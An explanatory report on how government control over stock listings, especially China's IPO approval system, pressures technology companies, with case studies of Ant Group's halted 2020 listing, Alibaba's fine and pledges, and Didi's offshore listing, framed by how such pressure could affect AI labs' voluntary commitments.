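# How Government Control over Stock Market Listings Changes Technology Companies and Their Commitments

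## How governments control access to capital markets, and why a threat can be enough

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. In most rich countries, a company that follows the listing rules can expect to be allowed to list. Elsewhere, officials can sometimes stop or delay a listing without having to apply a published test. This power, called a listing veto, lets a government influence much more than a company's share sales. China has used it most openly. Russia and the United States have put comparable pressure on technology companies in other ways, such as through control over corporate restructurings.

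This matters for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because they need very large sums of outside money and much of what they have promised about safety is voluntary. These voluntary commitments are public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or pausing that no law required when the company made them, and a company can usually drop one without breaking a law. If a government wanted a commitment dropped, restricting the company's access to capital would be an obvious way to apply pressure, and the threat alone might be enough.

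### What a listing gives a technology company

A company that sells new shares pays no interest on the proceeds and never has to return them, which suits a business that expects to lose money for years while it pays for research, chips and engineers. Banks are a poor substitute. Cong and Howell (2018), in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, note that China's banks are ill-suited to funding risky projects and tend to favour state-owned companies that innovate less. By 27 November 2026, 138 companies had raised 229.4 billion yuan through mainland IPOs that year, according to *A股IPO节奏或迎再平衡* (2026), a report published by the Chinese finance portal 金融界.

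A listing also lets early investors sell their stakes. Venture capital and private equity funds hold shares that are hard to resell, and they must eventually return money to their own investors. Many Chinese companies have therefore signed valuation adjustment agreements, which require them to list by an agreed date. If a company misses the date, it or its founders typically have to compensate the investors or buy them out. A delay can therefore cost the company or its founders money that they would not owe if their investors were willing to wait.

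A listing also matters to employees. Technology companies pay engineers partly in shares or share options, and employees can't turn shares into cash if nobody is allowed to buy them. Once the company lists, they can sell their shares at a daily market price. Until then, the company competes for the same engineers against listed rivals whose shares are easy to sell.

### Regulators that check and regulators that judge

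Under the United States' disclosure-based system, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know, and investors decide whether the shares are worth buying. According to the legal scholars Chen and Zhao (2023) in *The comprehensive implementation of the registration-based system of IPO regulation in China*, the reasoning is that officials in a developed market are unlikely to value a company better than investors do. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, though in practice companies waive that deadline while they answer questions from SEC staff. To block an offering, the SEC has to find something false or missing in the documents, offer the company a hearing, and defend its order in a federal appeals court if the company sues.

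Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, took 20 days in June 2021 to get from its public filing to trading in New York. (Companies usually send the SEC confidential drafts beforehand, so the real review takes longer than that count suggests.)

China used a merit-based system from 1999 to 2023. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which controls listings on the mainland, checked whether a company's documents were true, often by sending investigators, and then judged whether the shares were worth investing in. A decent argument for this system is that officials may well spot a bad company that retail investors would miss. The Shanghai exchange had about 264 million retail investors at the end of 2020, compared with 0.8 million institutional ones.

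Companies could not be sure whether or when they would be approved. The CSRC published no detailed criteria for its judgement, so it could turn down a company that met every written requirement, and its examinations had no time limit. Among companies that it cleared in 2016, those listing on the main boards took 887 days on average to reach the market. The fastest company on any board took 224 days and the slowest 56 months. Cong and Howell put the queue late that year at 726 companies.

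The CSRC also used approvals to manage the market as a whole. In July 1994 it stopped approving IPOs after a steep fall in share prices, reasoning that fewer new shares would leave more money for existing ones. In 2010 it held back all other IPOs for a week to make way for the state-owned Agricultural Bank of China. Cong and Howell (2020), in *Corporate Innovation and IPO Interventions*, count nine suspensions between 1994 and 2015. They lasted between 94 and 409 days, and nobody knew at the start of each one when it would end.

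### The registration system and the discretion it left

In 2019, China began replacing the merit system with a registration system, starting with STAR, Shanghai's new technology board. The CSRC extended the registration system to the main boards in February 2023. According to Caixin's *China Completes Rollout of New IPO System With Inclusion of Main Boards* (2023), this gave markets and investors more say over what a company is worth.

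A company that wants to list now hires a sponsor, a bank with a CSRC licence that vouches for the documents, and applies to an exchange. The exchange has five working days to accept or refuse the file, and 20 more to send its first questions. After rounds of questions and answers, five members of the exchange's listing committee meet to consider the application. If the exchange approves it, the CSRC has 20 working days to register the company or refuse. The Shenzhen exchange's review rules (深圳证券交易所, 2024) give the exchange and the CSRC three months in total, and the company up to three more to answer questions. Once registered, the company can sell its shares at any time within a year.

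Since the reform, the CSRC no longer rules on whether shares are a good investment. Chen and Zhao report that companies took an average of 228 days to go from application to trading on the STAR board between July 2019 and November 2020, compared with 550 days on the main boards, which still used the old system. The new rules probably don't account for the whole gap, because the boards listed different kinds of companies and the STAR board was a showpiece. Despite these changes, Chen and Zhao conclude that the uncertainty for companies persists.

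Officials have discretion over a listing when they are not bound by a test or a deadline and no effective appeal can undo their decision. On paper, the Chinese system has a test, a deadline and an appeal process, but officials can get around each of them.

Article 13 of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC)'s IPO registration measures, *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023), requires a company's business to fit the state's industrial policy, which the government can change at will. Under Article 3, the STAR board gives priority to companies that serve national strategy and, among other things, have a good social image. CSRC staff check the fit with industrial policy themselves from the day the exchange receives the application, and the Shenzhen exchange can end a review on that ground without asking its listing committee.

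The deadline protects companies least when their applications are politically sensitive. The clock stops while officials inspect the company on site, order a special check, consult industry experts or ask a higher authority for instructions. Exchange staff must ask the CSRC for instructions whenever an application involves a "major sensitive matter" or a major stir in public opinion. A delay can also become a refusal, because the CSRC ends the application if a formal suspension of the registration stage lasts more than three months.

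A company that the exchange rejects can ask for a review within five working days. Other members of the same exchange's listing committee conduct the review, and the rejection stands in the meantime. A company that withdraws its own application, perhaps after a private conversation with its bank, gets no review. Chinese administrative law in principle allows a company to challenge a refusal by the CSRC, but a challenge takes time the company may not have and sets it against the regulator to which it will have to apply again.

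The exchanges aren't independent of the CSRC either. It appoints their general managers and between a third and a half of their council members, and can dismiss them. Chen and Zhao compare the exchanges to marionettes. Even after registration, the CSRC can order a company at any point before trading starts to postpone over any major matter that might affect the offering. Chen and Zhao attribute the November 2020 halt of Ant Group's listing to this power. The halt came two days before trading was due to begin. One person quoted in Inquirer's early 2023 report *China's latest IPO reform seen unlikely to flood markets with new issuance* expected no great change: "Paternalism and politics continue to play a big role."

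Regulators can bypass the written rules altogether through informal guidance, unpublished instructions to banks or companies that people in Chinese finance often call window guidance. According to Reuters' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports* (2026), three people told the Financial Times in early November 2026 that the CSRC had met investment banks and told them to pause IPOs until markets recovered. The CSI300 index of large Chinese companies had just fallen 8.5% in a month. Reuters could not verify the story. In *IPO要暂停了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 中金在线, industry insiders confirmed that some brokers had heard of a slowdown or even a pause, but thought a tightening more likely than a blanket halt. The 2023 measures let companies choose when to sell shares, so if the Financial Times's sources are right, the CSRC overrode that provision in a few meetings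 without amending it.

The figures in Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026) are consistent with a tightening that began well before October's slump. The mainland exchanges accepted 242 new applications in the first half of the year but only six between July and early November. Some of that drop is surely seasonal, because audited accounts normally go out of date six months after the period they cover. Companies with December accounts therefore have good reason to file by the end of June.

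The exchanges passed 39 of the 40 applications they reviewed in the second half, and 99 of 103 in the first. Review or registration ended early for 43 companies in the second half, up from 32 in the first. Officials who want fewer listings therefore have little need to reject companies in public, because they can accept fewer applications and let others lapse. Tian Lihui, a finance scholar at Nankai University, says applications often lapsed because a company's earnings fell after it applied and it no longer qualified, especially in the chip industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company withdrew for that reason or because of a phone call from an official.

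### What a threat costs: an illustration

The numbers here are invented, apart from one that the text marks as real. Suppose that a listing now is worth $30 billion to a company, compared with never listing. The company is considering an act that the government dislikes. It might be a critical public statement, or a refusal to hand over data. If the company goes ahead, the chance of a block rises from 5% to 20%. The expected cost of the act is the extra 15 percentage points times the value of the listing:

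0.15 × $30bn = $4.5bn

The company refrains unless the act is worth more than $4.5 billion to it, and very few public statements are worth that much. The listing would still go through four times out of five if the company acted, but the risk is enough to deter it, so the government gets its way without blocking any listing.

Some blocks are only delays. Suppose the listing goes ahead 16 months late (this is the real number, roughly the average wait between approval and listing for the companies that got stuck in the two freezes Cong and Howell studied). At a discount rate of 10% a year, $30 billion that arrives 16 months late is worth

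$30bn ÷ 1.10^(16/12) ≈ $26.4bn

today. The delay has cost about 12% of the value, or $3.6 billion. If that is all a block means, the disliked act has an expected cost of 0.15 × $3.6bn, about $0.54 billion, which is much less frightening than $4.5 billion. But discounting counts only the passage of time. It leaves out investors who can demand their money back once a contractual listing date has gone by, engineers who leave, and rivals who reach the market first. For a company that is running out of cash, a long delay may be as bad as a permanent block.

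If the red line is unclear, the company may also drop acts that the government doesn't mind. Suppose it is weighing ten acts, each worth $100 million to it, and knows that the government objects to one of them but doesn't know which. Each act has a one in ten chance of being the one that raises the risk of a block, so its expected cost is 0.1 × $4.5bn = $450 million, and the company drops all ten. With a published line, it would have dropped one and kept the other nine, worth $900 million. Even a chance of just over 2% is enough to make the company drop an act worth $100 million. The officials may never find out that they prevented nine acts they had no objection to.

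Threats are hard to study because when one works, the company does not appear on a list of blocked companies. A company that keeps quiet may be afraid of the regulator or may have had nothing to say.

### Hold-up and the value of waiting

A government that wanted companies to invest freely could promise not to abuse its veto, but it would have trouble making the promise believable. Economists call this problem hold-up. One side spends money it cannot recover on a deal that depends on the other side, which can then demand more because the first side would lose more by walking away than by giving in. A state with a listing veto cannot easily commit not to do this later, because it would still have the power to break its promise.

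Chinese companies spend one to three years restructuring and preparing documents before they apply to list, and then they wait. By the time an official asks for something, a company has put years of work into an application it cannot use elsewhere. None of the 350 companies in Cong and Howell's sample gave up and listed abroad. Cong and Howell mention two possible reasons: the resources already spent and the hope of a better price at home.

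Promises about listings in China have a mixed record. From late 2019 the CSRC stressed that it would make IPOs routine and shorten the queue, and in May 2020 Cong and Howell hoped for continued progress towards transparent rules with little ad hoc intervention. Ant Group's listing was halted that November. Such promises would be more credible if a court could quickly overrule the regulator, so the lack of an appeal matters as much as the vague test.

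The value of waiting is a separate effect, which can delay investment even if no official ever asks a company for anything. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a research project costs $100 million, which the company cannot get back. The project will be worth $180 million if the company manages to list and $40 million if it doesn't, with even odds. Its average value is $110 million, so starting today brings an expected gain of $10 million. But if the company waits a year to learn whether it can list, it can go ahead only in the good case. That gives it an even chance of an $80 million gain a year from now, worth about $36 million today at the same 10% rate. So the company waits, even though starting today would bring an expected gain.

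Economists call the ability to delay an investment a real option. Waiting is worth most when uncertainty is large and the spending is hard to reverse. Research spending is especially hard to reverse because a company can't sell a half-finished experiment. Cong and Howell use this theory to explain why companies stuck in an IPO freeze applied for fewer patents. Hold-up pushes a company towards what officials want, but the value of waiting can make it do less of everything, including research that the same officials would like to see.

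### What limits the threat

Governments want successful listings too. China set up the STAR board to fund technology that it would otherwise have to buy abroad. In 2018 it opened a fast track for companies in AI, cloud computing, bioscience and advanced manufacturing, and cleared a Foxconn company in 36 days. In 2026, a difficult year for many other applicants, the memory chip maker ChangXin and the robot maker Unitree secured registration in three to six months. A company that the state badly wants to list has some reason to doubt that officials would block it, though they halted Ant Group's listing despite the company's size and fame. Freezes also hurt the state. Cong and Howell found that they coincided with lower venture capital investment in China, even from American firms active there.

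The company may also have other sources of money. It may have profits or a rich parent, or private investors may be willing to keep paying. In that case the $30 billion is the wrong number to multiply, because what the company stands to lose is only the difference between listing and its next best option. The illustration changes a good deal with what the company believes:

| What the company believes | Expected cost of the disliked act |
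| --- | --- |
| A block is permanent; the risk goes from 5% to 20% | 0.15 × $30bn = $4.5bn |
| A block means a 16-month delay | 0.15 × $3.6bn = $0.54bn |
| Officials want the listing, so the risk goes only from 5% to 7% | 0.02 × $30bn = $0.6bn |
| Private money could replace most of the listing, which adds only $3bn | 0.15 × $3bn = $0.45bn |

The company goes ahead with an act worth $1 billion to it in every row except the top one. That row covers private companies that lose money, soon need much more funding and have nowhere else to raise it. For Chinese technology companies, the obvious alternative was a foreign stock exchange, until the CSRC began to require its clearance for listings abroad as well.

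## Ant Group's halted listing and Alibaba's response, 2020 to 2026

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app that about a billion people used in 2020. Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce company, owns a third of Ant. Jack Ma, who co-founded both companies, controlled just over half of Ant's votes at the time. That autumn Ant was about to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong in what would have been the largest IPO in history, with estimates of its size ranging from $34 billion to $37 billion. Officials stopped the listing two days before trading was due to start.

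Ant could operate without the money from the listing, having reported a profit of about 21.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2020. Yet over the next few years Ant restructured its lending business, Ma gave up control of Ant, and Alibaba promised large sums to causes that the government favoured. The halt alone can't explain all of these changes, because the state also issued Ant's licences and could fine Alibaba.

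### From the speech to the halt

Ant filed for the listing on 25 August 2020, and the CSRC registered the Shanghai half on 21 October. Three days later, on the day Ant settled its share price, Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai that China's vice president had opened. He accused the banks of a "pawnshop" mentality, meaning they lent only against collateral, and called the regulators too academic and too far from the market. He also said the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital a bank must hold, were the wrong medicine for China.

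Officials answered within days. In an analysis published that November by TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, the investor Rui Ma describes three essays in the state-owned financial press that defended regulation. The essays appeared under pseudonyms, but readers believed that past and present central bankers had written them. Guo Wuping, an official at the banking regulator, wrote under his own name that Ant's two loan products infringed consumers' rights.

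On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's top executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules on online lending. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the meeting and the changed regulatory environment, which it said might leave Ant unable to meet the listing conditions. Ant then suspended the Hong Kong listing.

### Lending with other people's money

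The draft rules affected Ant's fastest-growing business, credit. Its two loan products were Huabei ("just spend"), which works like a credit card, and Jiebei ("just borrow"), which makes small loans. More than 500 million people had used one or the other in the previous year, at interest rates of a little over 15%. Credit brought in 39% of Ant's revenue, more than payments, and had more than tripled in three years.

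Ant found the borrowers and judged whether they would repay, but banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money and so bore most of the losses from defaults. Ant's income depended mainly on how much lending it arranged, so it had less reason to be careful than a bank that keeps its loans.

Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing who had approved Ant's lending licences there, described how little capital the business once needed. In TechNode's retelling of his account, Ant started with about $400 million of its own, borrowed about $800 million from banks, and lent out the total. It then bundled the loans into securities, sold them, and lent the proceeds again. The rules limited how much Ant could borrow but not how often it could repeat the cycle, because their drafters had assumed that lending out a batch of capital took months rather than the days Ant needed. After about 40 rounds,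 Ant had lent nearly $50 billion, more than 100 times its own capital.

That had stopped by 2018, when Ant cut the ratio to about three, apparently by agreement with regulators. The 2020 draft dealt with what remained. It capped loans at about $45,000 per person, which hardly mattered because Jiebei lent no more than that anyway. It also required an online lender to fund at least 30% of each loan that it made jointly with a bank. The think tank MERICS, in *China’s fintech giant Ant Financial reined in by politics*, puts Ant's own share until then at 2%. Ant's prospectus gave a total of about 2.15 trillion yuan in loans made through its platform. If the new rule had applied to all of them at once, Ant's share would have gone from

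0.02 × 2,150bn = 43bn yuan

to

0.30 × 2,150bn = 645bn yuan.

Chinese analysts estimated that Ant would need at least another $20 billion in capital, more than half of what the listing would have raised. The rules also undercut the share price. Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, told Hendrix (2024, *How China Regulates Tech*) that investors valued Ant at about $320 billion, more than JP Morgan, because it presented itself as a technology company. As a financial company, it would have been worth about a quarter of that.

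### Punishment or overdue regulation

Many Western reports treated the halt as punishment for the speech, and the timing supports that reading. When the CSRC cleared the offering on 21 October, Ant's business model was already well known and regulators had been negotiating over its leverage for years. If the lending had worried regulators enough to stop the listing, they could have held up the application in September with far less damage to China's reputation. People with knowledge of the deal told Reuters that Ma's comments had outraged officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally stopped the listing.

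Alternatively, regulators may have been late to deal with a dangerous lender. Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers, had recently collapsed in China and cost savers an estimated $115 billion. Students had killed themselves over online debts. In early October, a Huabei advertisement in which a working-class father borrows to give his daughter a decent birthday had caused an uproar. Officials probably started work on the draft rules well before 24 October, since nine days is very little time to write a national lending code. TechNode's analysis suggests that Ma knew the rules were coming and gave the speech as a last attempt to turn opinion against them.

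The rules also applied well beyond Ant. In February 2021 the banking regulator made the 30% share binding on banks that lent jointly with any online partner. JD Digits, a rival whose founder had made no such speech, had applied to list in Shanghai soon after Ant and dropped its application that spring.

Officials also had a good reason to act before 5 November. Once they had published the draft rules, letting trading start would have meant selling shares to the public at a price based on the old rules. But the same officials chose when to publish the draft, so this explains why they then stopped the listing, not why they published the draft that week.

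Other motives may have played a part. MERICS sees the halt as part of a wider Communist Party effort to keep control of finance, at a time when the central bank was testing its own digital currency. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2021 that officials had also looked into who stood to profit from the listing.

A TechNode writer asked investors, founders and engineers in China about the halt, and none of them thought it was meant to put Ma in his place. This is weak evidence because they were her own contacts, they spoke within days of the event, and some may not have felt free to say anything else.

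The documents show that worry about Ant's lending predated Ma's speech, that the new rules were real, and that officials halted an offering they had cleared less than two weeks earlier. They don't show whether Ant would have listed first and faced the new rules afterwards if Ma had kept quiet. Regulators followed that order with Didi, opening an investigation two days after it listed in New York in 2021. The regulators published no account of their deliberations on Ant, and Ant never sued, so no court examined them. In the interview with Hendrix, Zhang estimated that the halt came mostly from genuine regulatory concern, while the speech pushed officials to take the matter to the top leadership. This seems about right to me on the evidence, though nobody outside the government can check it.

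Ant lost what would have been the largest IPO in history ten days after Ma criticised regulators. The timing may have mattered more to other founders than the regulators' motive. Founders with their own listings to protect could reasonably decide to stay quiet even if they thought the lending rules were the real cause.

### The fine on Alibaba

On 24 December 2020 the market regulator announced in a single sentence on its website that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and its rivals'. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% the next trading day, cutting its market value by over $100 billion. In April 2021 the regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, then the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales, and the law allowed up to 10%.

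Alibaba's shares rose 7% on the news of the fine because investors had feared worse. The one-sentence announcement of the investigation had already cost them more than 35 times as much as the fine. Zhang thinks the regulator intended that loss, because it had not announced investigations in that way before. If she is right, officials keep a power similar to a listing veto after a company lists, since they can cut its market value whenever they like by signalling that it is out of favour.

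Alibaba thanked the regulators for the fine and promised to do better. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) contrasts this response with that of American technology companies, which fight their regulators in court. The practice Alibaba gave up had hurt merchants and competitors, and antitrust authorities in many countries would have objected to it, so the fine is hard to read as pure retaliation for what Ma said.

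### Why Chinese regulation swings

In Zhang's explanation of the sudden change of treatment, China's top leaders have enormous power but little specialist knowledge, so they leave most decisions to agencies. Agency officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so while the leadership wanted the internet industry to grow, an official who went after Alibaba risked a lot and gained little. The anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 made officials even more reluctant to take the initiative. They also had little reason to report bad news to their superiors, so the leaders heard about problems late.

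Ant called itself a technology company to avoid financial rules, and it played agencies with overlapping powers off against each other. Some companies sold shares to politically connected investors, which aligned those investors' interests with their own. Customers and merchants could complain, but censorship kept their complaints from spreading widely until a problem became a scandal.

When the leaders finally step in, every agency overreaches to show its loyalty, and courts rarely stop it. Share prices fall and investors leave, but the leaders are also slow to learn of this, and they reverse course when they do. In her 2022 article Zhang called this the HAPPY model, after the hierarchical process, the adaptable leadership, the parochial regulators, the pliant firms and a public that has to yelp to be heard. Her book *High Wire* (2024) reduces the model to hierarchy, volatility and fragility,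 by which she means that well-meant rules produce bad results because officials impose them abruptly. The campaign against technology companies began in late 2020 and ended about 18 months later.

By "pliant" Zhang doesn't mean meek. Chinese companies obey orders quickly and rarely sue, but they go on lobbying for better ones.

The model fits the Ant case well, but perhaps too easily. Zhang treats the speech as the moment when regulators could no longer keep the matter from the leaders. Yet the agencies had been dealing with Ant's leverage since at least 2018, so the information must have been blocked between the agencies and the top leaders, where outsiders can't observe it. The model also predicts that enforcement will swing but not when, so almost any history of enforcement would fit it.

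Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, complains that Zhang collected more than 1,000 Chinese court judgments and then gave them very little space. Yan also finds the word "regulation" too generous. When Yan did research at Chinese internet companies more than a decade ago, many kept a room for the police, who could take control of an office by unplugging its broadband connection. Companies now must also have a Party branch, which Yan thinks makes regulation in the Western sense largely redundant.

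Yeo, reviewing *High Wire* in *Pacific Affairs*, credits Zhang with showing how much of the system operates through local governments and the companies themselves, even under Xi. But Yeo doubts Zhang's claim that state pressure can make platforms govern themselves more democratically. Yeo argues that platforms that set up user panels and similar bodies were mostly protecting their own operations. Yeo also finds it odd to describe the internet regulator as short of capacity when earlier chapters show its political power. If Zhang is right, a company like Ant can expect the pressure to ease if it avoids attracting attention, whereas on Yan's account the pressure persists between campaigns.

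### Ant's lending business and its owner

In April 2021 Ant agreed to apply to become a financial holding company, supervised by the central bank, and to separate its payment app from its loans. That June a new licensed company, half owned by Ant, opened to take over the lending services Huabei and Jiebei. The new company's capital rose from 8 billion yuan to 18.5 billion after the regulator approved an increase at the end of 2022. As part of that increase, a company controlled by the city of Hangzhou took a 10% stake. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and said that most of its problems had been fixed.

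Some of Ant's overhaul would probably have happened without the halt. Ant had already paid about $600 million for the consumer finance licence in August 2020, before the speech, and the government had designated it a financial holding company that September. The halt deprived Ant of at least $34 billion in new capital, which would have made the overhaul much easier. It also took away Ant's bargaining position, because any future listing now depended on finishing the overhaul to the regulators' satisfaction.

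Ant's value fell 73%, from 2.1 trillion yuan on the eve of the planned listing to 567 billion in 2023, according to the Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026), in *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕*. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier one was what investors were willing to pay before the lending rules changed and the later one came from Ant's offer to buy back shares. Zhang estimates that reclassifying Ant from a technology company to a financial one would have cut its value by about three quarters even if the listing had not been halted.

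The change in control is harder to put down to lending rules. Until January 2023 Ma held only about a tenth of Ant's shares by value but controlled the body that voted for two partnerships, which together owned 53.46% of the company. Ant then split the votes among ten people, five for each partnership. Ma kept a fifth of the votes in a partnership that owns 31.04% of Ant:

0.2 × 31.04% ≈ 6.2%

Nobody has controlled Ant since, and a majority of its directors were to be independent. The shareholders' economic interests stayed as they were.

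No government order to Ma has become public. He had stepped down as Alibaba's chairman in 2019 and had undertaken before the halt to reduce his economic interest in Ant, so he may have wanted to let go. But that undertaking didn't cover his votes, and the 2020 prospectus still had him in control. The timing was also expensive. Under Chinese listing rules, a company that changes hands must wait three years before listing on the main boards and two before listing on the STAR board, and Hong Kong asks for one. If Ant had wanted a quick listing and felt free to choose, it would have changed control in 2020 or left things alone. Pressure from officials seems to me the likelier explanation, or at least a belief at Ant that regulators would not forgive a company that Ma still ran. (The state also took small shareholdings with special rights in some Alibaba units.)

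### Ma's silence

Ma had been one of the most talkative businessmen in China, but after 24 October 2020 he did not appear in public for 88 days. He missed the final of a contest for African entrepreneurs that he had founded and was supposed to judge. On 20 January 2021 he reappeared in a short video for rural teachers, and Alibaba's shares jumped. He spent much of the next two years abroad, partly in Japan, then returned to China in March 2023 and visited a school in Hangzhou.

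Jack Ma returned to public life gradually. In December 2024 he spoke to Ant's employees about AI at the company's twentieth anniversary. On 17 February 2025 he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in Beijing, which investors took as a sign that the government wanted private business to invest again. As far as is publicly known, he has not repeated anything like his criticism of the regulators.

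Of all the changes at Ant and Alibaba, Ma's silence is the one I would most confidently attribute to the events of that autumn. Retirement would explain fewer appearances, but not a sudden disappearance in the middle of a television contest. Neither competition nor slower growth gives a businessman a reason to hide. Outsiders can't tell whether he feared the regulators or his companies asked him to keep quiet.

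Other founders stepped back at about the same time. Colin Huang resigned as chairman of the shopping platform Pinduoduo in March 2021, and Zhang Yiming announced in May that he would step down as chief executive of ByteDance. Both gave personal reasons, which may have been sincere, though a founder acting out of fear would have given similar ones.

### Alibaba's promises and its spending

On 2 September 2021 Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan by 2025 on "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. The sum was about five and a half times the antitrust fine. The projects included a 20 billion yuan fund, better insurance for delivery workers, and help for poorer regions. They also included investment in technology and support for small companies that sell abroad, which Alibaba already had commercial reasons to pay for. Outsiders cannot easily tell how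 much of the 100 billion was new money.

The halt of Ant's listing probably wasn't the direct cause of Alibaba's pledge. Xi had made common prosperity a priority in August 2021, and Tencent, Alibaba's rival, pledged the same amount that year without having had a listing stopped. Both companies were responding to the broader campaign, which began with the halt. Ordinary commercial pressure would not have led two competitors to announce matching pledges under the same slogan within weeks of each other, though shareholders might well have accepted a smaller programme as good publicity.

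Alibaba made a much larger commitment on 24 February 2025, a week after Xi's meeting with the entrepreneurs. It said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten years combined. A company needs more than a week to plan data centres on that scale, just as regulators need more than nine days to write a lending code, so the dates alone don't show that Alibaba was repaying a favour.

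Alibaba also had strong business reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model in January 2025 that set off a rush of demand, and American companies that faced no listing veto were spending far more. Amazon alone expected to spend about $100 billion that year. Scholars use the term "proactive alignment" for adopting state priorities before any order to do so. This is hard to tell apart from commerce when customers are paying for what the state wants.

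The spending since then has followed demand quite closely. Alibaba Group invested about 120 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over the four quarters to September 2025. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the 380 billion yuan plan now looked a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. By 2026 the company was spending almost 120 billion yuan in half a year, with capital expenditure of 67.8 billion in the second quarter and 50.5 billion in the third, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Cloud revenue grew 53% in the third quarter, and revenue from AI products more than doubled for the thirteenth quarter in a row.

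Over the same period Alibaba spent heavily on a delivery price war that officials did not want. In Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Investments in AI and Comprehensive Consumption Underpin Solid Q2 Results* (2025), management named AI with cloud computing as one priority and consumption as the other. Spending on consumption included subsidies for very fast deliveries, where Alibaba was competing with JD and Meituan. In July 2025 regulators summoned all three companies' delivery businesses and asked them to compete more sensibly. Alibaba's operating income still fell 85% in the September quarter, to 5.4 billion yuan, and the company named the subsidies among the causes. If Alibaba had been taking its investment plans from the government, it would have cut the subsidies sooner.

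Chips are a less clear case. Wu said in November 2026 that Alibaba would use a growing share of domestic computing power, including chips of its own design, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Beijing wants this, but a company that couldn't rely on foreign supplies would do the same, and Wu told investors that changing export controls might force Alibaba to reduce its long-term data centre plans.

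Zhang thought at first that the crackdown had pushed money out of consumer apps and into the advanced technology the state preferred. She told Hendrix that it had probably widened the gap with the United States instead, because companies that lose 60% to 75% of their market value have less to invest and attract fewer bold founders. Some of the loss in market value had other causes. China's consumers were spending cautiously, and Pinduoduo's parent company, under the same regulators, overtook Alibaba in market value at the end of 2023. The state did not take Alibaba's customers away, although it had ended the exclusive deals that tied merchants to its platform.

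### Ant's parts approach the market

Ant said in December 2024 that it had no plans to list, and by January 2026 the last of the waiting periods after Ma's exit had ended. Ant does not urgently need to raise money. 新浪科技's *蚂蚁集团上半年利润增长17%，将持续投入AI* (2026) estimates from Alibaba's share that Ant's profit for the first half of 2026 was about 15.2 billion yuan, up 17% from a year earlier but still some 30% below the first half of 2020. The comparison is rough, because gains on investments lifted the 2026 figure and spending on new technology lowered it.

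In March 2024 Ant gave three subsidiaries their own boards: Ant International, which handles payments abroad from Singapore, the database company OceanBase, and Ant Digital Technologies, which sells AI and other software to businesses. All three were looking for outside money by the summer of 2026. Ant International raised $1.2 billion from Ant, Alibaba and other investors (Liu, 2026, *Fintech firm Ant International raises US$1.2b to fuel global growth*). 信報's *螞蟻國際傳融資78億 或為香港上市鋪路* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that Ant International could be valued at $10 billion or more and might list in Hong Kong as early as that year.

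OceanBase expected to raise more than 4 billion yuan at a valuation above 24 billion yuan, according to 财新网's *蚂蚁旗下数据库OceanBase首轮融资超40亿元 投后估值超240亿元* (2026). The investors include funds backed by the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen. OceanBase's chief executive said on 24 November that the company was ready for an IPO. In August, people close to Ant had told Caijing that it was too early to discuss listings and that none of the three had begun to prepare for one.

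The Ant subsidiaries that look closest to listing suit the authorities better than Ant itself did in 2020. OceanBase makes Chinese database software that can replace foreign products, and an investor told Caijing that the STAR board would welcome it. Ant International does its business outside mainland China. Neither company runs the mainland consumer lending that alarmed regulators, and there is no sign of a plan to list that business. Alibaba is taking a similar route with its chip designer, T-Head, which filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *11月11日国内四大证券报纸、重要财经媒体头版头条内容精华摘要* (2026).

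Investors also favor AI companies. One told Caijing that a financial technology company is worth about 30 times its annual profit and an AI company more than 80 times. Ant announced an "AI First" strategy in 2023 and spent nearly 80 billion yuan on technology from 2023 to 2025. Regulators objected in 2020 when Ant called itself a technology company, which could also have raised its valuation, but the government prefers the AI label.

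## Didi's New York listing and the overseas listing rules that followed

Ant needed the CSRC's approval to list in Shanghai. The ride-hailing company Didi instead listed in New York in June 2021, when no Chinese rule clearly required it to get permission first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had reportedly wanted Didi to wait. Over the next year, Didi lost most of its market value and its New York Stock Exchange listing, and the government wrote rules to stop companies from listing overseas without permission.

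### How a Chinese company could list without asking

Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Didi, like many Chinese technology companies, uses an offshore holding structure. Investors buy shares in DiDi Global, a Cayman Islands company that owns no part of the Chinese firms holding the key licences. Didi's founder, Cheng Wei, and four other people own the main firm. Contracts give the Cayman company the power to direct these firms and a claim on their profits. According to DiDi Global's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to American regulators for 2025, these firms brought in 91% of the company's revenue, and no Chinese court has tested the contracts.

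A 2006 rule required CSRC approval when Chinese owners set up an offshore company to buy their own business and list it abroad. Companies that relied on contracts instead of such a purchase generally took the view that the rule didn't cover them, and DiDi Global still calls the rule's application unclear.

### From the listing to the fine

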